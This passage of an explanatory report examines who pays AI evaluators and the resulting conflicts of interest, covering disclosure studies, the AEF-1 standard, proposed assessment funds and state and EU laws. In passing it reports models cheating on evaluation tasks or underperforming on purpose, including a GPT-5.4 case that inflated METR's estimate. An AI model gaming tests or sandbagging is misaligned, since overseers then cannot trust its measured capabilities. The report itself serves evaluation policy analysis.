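Other researchers have found conditions in which disclosure helps, and Cain and Banker (2020) discuss three examples in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisors could build a reputation and their listeners got feedback. Church and Kuang found the same effect when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisors were reminded of a professional duty to put clients first.

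Cain and Banker reply that advisors in these experiments were often telling provable lies. In Koch and Schmidt's version, advisors knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so anyone who suggested a figure outside it was lying. Real experts can usually believe their own biased advice. The objection is reasonable, though Cain has a stake in the dispute as an author of the original experiment. Another experiment, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, found deception and mistrust equally common with and without disclosure. Disclosure may therefore backfire, but it does not do so reliably.

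AI evaluation has features of both sets of experiments. Readers can rarely prove that an evaluator stopped searching too early, so Larkfield has the deniability that Cain and Banker worry about. But Larkfield will probably test more models, and other people can contradict its findings after release, so it has a reputation to protect. Most of its readers will read the report in private and have little reason to feel awkward about doubting it, though an official who works with Larkfield every month might find that harder. Disclosure seems less likely to backfire here than between strangers who meet once, but no one has tested this with evaluators.

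Disclosure works better when people can compare conflicted advice with advice from someone who has no conflict. Robertson, a law professor, found that disclosure improved laypeople's decisions when unbiased advisors were also available, but could hurt them when the conflicted advice happened to be sound. Loewenstein and colleagues also found that people gave less weight to a conflicted advisor after hearing from an unconflicted one, but only when both opinions arrived together and were clearly labeled. An AI evaluator that refuses company money could therefore make its paid rivals' disclosures more useful, because readers could compare the two reports, provided that the company had given both evaluators access.

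Disclosure might also deter people from accepting conflicts of interest, but the evidence from American medicine is discouraging. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a 2019 study by Chen and colleagues, looked at states that required public posting of drug companies' payments to doctors. Payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose among those who had accepted more. Doctors may have decided that appearing on a public list was worth it for a large consulting fee but not for a free lunch. An AI evaluator might similarly turn down a company's small grant and keep its largest contract. Still, public attention can sometimes change a large deal, as when Epoch AI negotiated much better terms with OpenAI after the FrontierMath controversy.

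### How doctors react to a funding line

Readers also have to use what an evaluator discloses. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published a randomised study of 269 American specialists in internal medicine. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read three short summaries of trials of invented drugs. The researchers varied the quality of the trials and whether the summary named a large drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (the main American public funder of medical research), or didn't mention funding. The doctors recognised the better trials, but among trials of equal quality, they found company-funded ones less credible and were less inclined to act on them.

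The participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published the study. This may have made them focus more on the funder than they would at work. Two later experiments hid their purpose and found no clear effect.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, emailed 1,566 Dutch psychiatrists a link to one of four summaries of an invented drug trial, and 395 of them completed the survey. On a ten-point scale, the average credibility score was 4.64 with a note of company funding and 4.76 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When asked directly, the psychiatrists strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results, but they didn't apply this belief to the summary they read.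 They did give the trial a lower score if it reported that the new drug had worked well.

Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, showed each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials, with or without the company's name and the authors' ties to the funder. The doctors' average confidence was 0.4 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 when both were listed, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a modest one remains possible.

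Doctors also disagree about whether to discount a trial because of its funder. The journal's editor argued that doctors should judge the full report on its quality. But according to the blog post, trials involve many decisions that no report can record in full, and the Cochrane review supports that view. Still, as The Incidental Economist points out, nobody knows how large the discount should be, and public funders may have biases of their own. Someone who reads that Corvane paid Larkfield has the same difficulty, because ignoring the payment may mean trusting the report too much, and dismissing the report may mean losing the only outside evidence about the model.

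Researchers could repeat these experiments with AI evaluations fairly cheaply. They could give several hundred policy officials the same summary of a model test, varying only whether it says the company paid, says a foundation paid, or names no funder. The officials shouldn't know what the study is about. Unlike a version of the Gujarat experiment, this wouldn't require any AI company's cooperation.

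## Standards and laws on who may pay an evaluator

Since 2025, evaluators, AI companies and legislators have written conditions for independent testing. Few of these bar the tested company from paying the evaluator. The stricter ones limit what the payment can depend on or require the evaluator to disclose it. Two proposals would have companies pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluator.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

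The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations, launched in December 2025 at an event in San Diego. In its invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations, which the forum named *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The standard's first-named author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce and is a former acting director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government.

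AEF-1 applies to single evaluations, so an evaluator can comply in one and not in the next. According to Adan and colleagues' summary of the terms, the evaluator must at least be able to put its own questions to the model, and ideally also see the model's internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to repeat and vary its tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

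SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it, is an example of how a member applies the standard's funding terms. It published its policy on company fees in a newsletter post about how it assesses models. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of a test and takes nothing from others. It never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it does not let AI developers use funding to control its work. In each public report, it states whether anyone funded the test and lists other relevant conflicts. Under the same reporting rule, Epoch AI would have had to disclose OpenAI's funding in the FrontierMath paper in November 2024 or refuse the clause that required OpenAI's permission.

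AEF-1 also has a recusal rule. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a November 2026 paper by Uma Kalkar and three co-authors, people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in it. A tester at the invented evaluator Larkfield whose husband owns shares in the invented AI company Corvane would have to step aside. But the rule covers individuals, so it wouldn't apply to an evaluator that owns AI stocks as an organisation, as Epoch AI does, or to a donor with billions of dollars in Corvane shares.

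It is hard to tell who has signed up, because there doesn't seem to be a public register of adopters. SecureBio describes itself as one of the members that developed and adopted the standard. The speakers at the launch came from Transluce, AVERI, METR, SecureBio and RAND, among others, but speaking at a launch is not a commitment to comply. No outside body appears to check compliance either. If Larkfield adopted AEF-1 and then hid a payment, the only penalty would be damage to its reputation if somebody found out. SecureBio has promised a time-stamped log of changes to its practices, which would let readers see when a term changed, whereas METR's pages are undated.

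Adan and colleagues object that the organisations that drafted standards like AEF-1 mostly had the resources to meet them already. In a 2025 joint exercise between government AI institutes, for example, Kenyan researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing, but the tests ran on another institute's platform, and there is no record that Kenya ran any models itself. An evaluator in that position can't meet a minimum standard for access, even if its funding is independent. The forum's members may also have been reluctant to ban company fees because the ban would have excluded some of them, including SecureBio.

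### What auditors propose and companies leave out

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships and for standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to enforce the rules, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The government would have final approval over the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, so Larkfield could lose its right to audit if it hid a payment.

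Their paper leaves open who should pay the auditor, though it urges people to explore alternatives to payment by the audited company. It also recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund published assessments of how good the auditors are. Companies would then help pay for assessments of their own auditors, which raises the same problem as paying the auditors directly. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and Transluce are among the authors, but the paper states that authorship doesn't imply endorsement by their employers, so it doesn't commit those evaluators to its recommendations.

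Other researchers have suggested disclosure rules for particular kinds of evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers evaluators who work inside a company, suggests that the contract could require them to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and that rotating evaluators could keep them from growing too close to the company. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) goes further on disclosure. Researchers who follow it report all support in cash or in kind, including free access to a model, and flag any from a company whose product they are testing. They also record who had authority over the design, the analysis and the decision to publish.

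Companies' own guidance barely mentions money. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) does not discuss evaluators' pay or conflicts of interest. It lists what a report should cover: the claim under test, the tasks, the system, the budget (tokens, attempts and running costs), the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and the checks on validity. It also covers several ways a result can mislead, such as a model cheating on a task or underperforming on purpose.

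OpenAI's 2026 guidance has no rule about paying evaluators, and one of OpenAI's examples shows why that matters. METR's tests of GPT-5.4 initially suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of them, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Because the estimate depended on which successes the reviewers judged genuine, readers would reasonably want to know who was paying the reviewers. OpenAI may have thought it had covered the subject in 2025, when it stated that its payments to assessors never depend on results. But it hopes that the 2026 guidance will inform national and international standards, and a standard based on that guidance alone would also have no rule about payment.

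The Frontier Model Forum (2025) report on outside assessments, which describes practices among the forum's member companies, treats independence mainly as a matter of method. It considers an assessor independent if the assessor applies its own tests and can challenge the developer's assumptions. The report allows a company's own staff to take part in some open-ended assessments, provided that they are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests. This kind of independence is valuable because a new method can find a danger that the developer's method missed. But Larkfield could use an entirely original method and still soften its conclusions to keep a client. On funding, the report does little more than call for "sustainable funding models".

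### A common fund that chooses the tester

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, roughly what large listed American companies pay for a financial audit.

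Suppose Corvane spends $40 billion a year on data centres and chips. It would owe the fund $20 million, enough for 50 tests at Larkfield's usual price of $400,000. The fund assigns Larkfield to test Corvane's next model and pays the invoice. If Larkfield's report is harsh, Corvane can't switch to another evaluator next time, because the fund makes that choice. Corvane's contribution also stays the same, because it depends on capital spending and not on the number or outcome of tests. Larkfield now has to impress the fund's managers, who don't have a product to sell.

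The fund's money would still come from industry. Corvane alone couldn't punish Larkfield, but if most tests came out badly, Corvane and its rivals could all cut their contributions or leave. Evaluators would depend on the whole industry instead of one client. That is an improvement, because a single harsh report is unlikely to make five competitors act together. But it would not protect evaluators who annoyed all five, for example by arguing that nobody should train larger models.

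Koivula and Tlaie try to limit industry's influence. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from companies and civil society, and philanthropists could contribute. Assessors who worked with only one company would rotate after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. But the plan relies on companies choosing to join. The heaviest penalty a voluntary fund could impose is probably expulsion, which would release the company from paying. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, would also convene the founding members and provide the first money.

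Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, is funded through a voluntary arrangement. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its money comes from a trust that Meta can't revoke and that started with $130 million spread over six years. The trust also holds the members' contracts, which can't be ended early without the trustees' consent. This protects individual members who rule against Meta, but the board as an institution still depends on the company, because the trust will run out of money unless Meta keeps adding to it.

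Kalkar and colleagues propose solving this problem by making contributions compulsory. Their model is again the PCAOB, which collects fees from listed companies by law and can take legal action against those that don't pay. Since 1992, American drug companies have similarly paid fees that fund the government's review of their products. A company that dislikes a finding can't withdraw a compulsory fee. It can still lobby legislators to lower the fee, but that is slower and more public than declining to renew a contract.

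Their proposal also has more detailed rules on what happens to the money:

- A fund administrator, which neither companies nor evaluators help govern, collects the fees and pays the evaluators.
- An allocation committee assigns the work. A company can object that an evaluator has a documented conflict or lacks the right qualifications, but it can't choose a replacement.
- Payment follows milestones, such as the delivery of the final report. Evaluators get no reward for a favourable result and none for finding more failures.
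- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto.
- Evaluators can't sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

An evaluator paid a bonus for each flaw it found would have a reason to exaggerate. The ban on rewards for failures addresses this bias, which people who worry about company money tend to overlook. The reserve would serve much the same purpose as the back-checks in the Gujarat experiment.

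The ban on selling advice draws on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars American financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Koivula and Tlaie cite the usual example, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. The ban would probably force FAR.AI to choose between consulting for a developer and evaluating it. It might also affect Apollo Research's sales of monitoring software, depending on whether a tool counts as advice.

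A compulsory fund would need several new institutions, including an administrator and a body to decide which evaluators qualify. Kalkar and colleagues also acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff. If only three organisations could test for scheming, and two had former Corvane employees in senior posts, the committee would have little choice about whom to assign.

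### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the only enacted law among these that sets a financial condition for mandatory AI audits. It requires large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit of their catastrophic-risk assessments every year from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies, and that the law doesn't name an authority to approve them.

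How strict the condition is depends on what "financially independent" means. If developers pay for their own audits, as listed companies do, the phrase has to allow an auditor to take some money from them. It would have to mean something closer to a cap on the share of income from one client, low enough that the auditor could survive losing that client. Larkfield might then qualify if Corvane supplied 5% of its income but not 60%, and somebody would have to decide the cases in between. The condition also refers to frontier companies in general. An auditor that earned 9% of its income from each of eight developers could survive losing any one of them, but it would depend on the industry for 72% of its income.

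California took a different approach in September 2026 with SB 813, which lets evaluators apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for official status as independent verification organisations. Applicants must demonstrate their expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut is piloting a similar scheme with up to five organisations, and a company whose system passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives companies a reason to seek verification, but it also makes a favourable finding worth money, which increases the temptation to look for a lenient verifier.

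Some bills would go further. An Ohio bill would license evaluators that show independence from the AI industry as a whole, and would let the state revoke the licence of any that lost that independence. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. A separate federal draft would protect such organisations from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That would make harsh reports safer to publish, but it would also remove one of the penalties for careless or lenient ones.

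The European Union's main provision on money is in its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which companies can follow to comply with the AI Act. According to Fortune, companies whose models could pose "systemic risks" must give external evaluators free access to test them. Requiring this in-kind support makes sense because an evaluator that had to buy its tokens might be unable to afford a thorough test. But the evaluator still needs donors or clients to pay its staff.

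California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't appear to require disclosure of evaluators' funding. Neither law is on Kalkar and colleagues' list of American laws and bills related to independent verification as of October 2026. So it seems Corvane could satisfy both laws and cite Larkfield's test without mentioning the $400,000 fee.

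| Text | Force | Terms on payment | Terms on other conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | No pay that depends on results; fees allowed, judging by SecureBio's practice | Disclosure; recusal for people with direct equity in the company |
| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Disclosure; alternatives to payment by the audited company left for further work | Cooling-off periods; an "auditor of auditors" |
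| OpenAI playbook | Company guidance | None | None |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Industry guidance | Calls for sustainable funding | Independent judgement and methods |
| Koivula and Tlaie | Proposal for a voluntary fund | The fund selects and pays | Rotation; a channel for reporting interference |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Proposal for a compulsory fund | The fund selects and pays; no reward for good or bad findings | Recusal; no sale of advice to evaluated companies |
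| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Auditors "financially independent" from frontier companies | None found |
| California SB 813 | Law, voluntary for developers | None found | Evaluators must demonstrate independence to a state agency |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act | Free model access for external evaluators | None found |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Law | None found | None found |

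### METR and SecureBio under the strictest terms

Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory fund has the strictest terms in the table. METR, which refuses company money, meets most of the financial terms. It charges companies nothing for its reviews, so its pay can't depend on what it finds. It has never taken money from an AI company, so it can't have sold the advice it gave OpenAI on safety experiments in 2025. It is less clear whether METR's free tokens fit the terms, because the companies it tests supply them directly, and the fund is meant to put an intermediary between companies and evaluators.

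METR took no fee, but it does worse on the terms unrelated to fees in the proposal, which is the strictest text. No committee assigned METR to Anthropic, which agreed to the work and could have refused it. The proposal also bars companies from suppressing findings, but METR gave Anthropic a veto over its 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic didn't use the veto.

SecureBio fails the main financial term because it takes money directly from some of the firms whose models it tests. Its published policy on who controls the findings is stricter than the terms METR accepted for that review. Developers see SecureBio's reports in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot redact unfavourable results. SecureBio also tells readers whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. It keeps some test tasks entirely private and withholds the solutions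 to the others from companies, so it wouldn't have given OpenAI the kind of access that Epoch AI gave it to FrontierMath. These are SecureBio's own descriptions of its practice, whereas METR disclosed what it accepted in a particular agreement, including an embarrassing term.

Neither evaluator could pass the whole test today, whatever it did about money, because no fund or committee exists to assign it work.

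Illinois's condition is looser but will bind auditors from 2028. METR would almost certainly count as financially independent on its cash income, though a regulator could ask what its tokens are worth. SecureBio's position depends on how much of its income comes from developers, which it doesn't state in its post. Because its fees only cover costs, SecureBio would lose less from a cancelled test than if it made a profit, since it would also save the cost of running the test. But those costs include salaries, which it would still have to pay after a client left. Publishing the share of its income that comes from developers, as FAR.AI has promised to do, would help a regulator judge SecureBio's independence.

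The Illinois law also poses a problem for METR's policy. If METR became an auditor under SB 315 and still refused payment, its donors would be covering the cost of a legal obligation for some of the richest companies in the world. If it charged for the audits, it would have to abandon the policy that sets it apart from SecureBio. A common fund might solve this, but METR would first have to decide whether money from AI companies still counted as theirs when it came through a fund.
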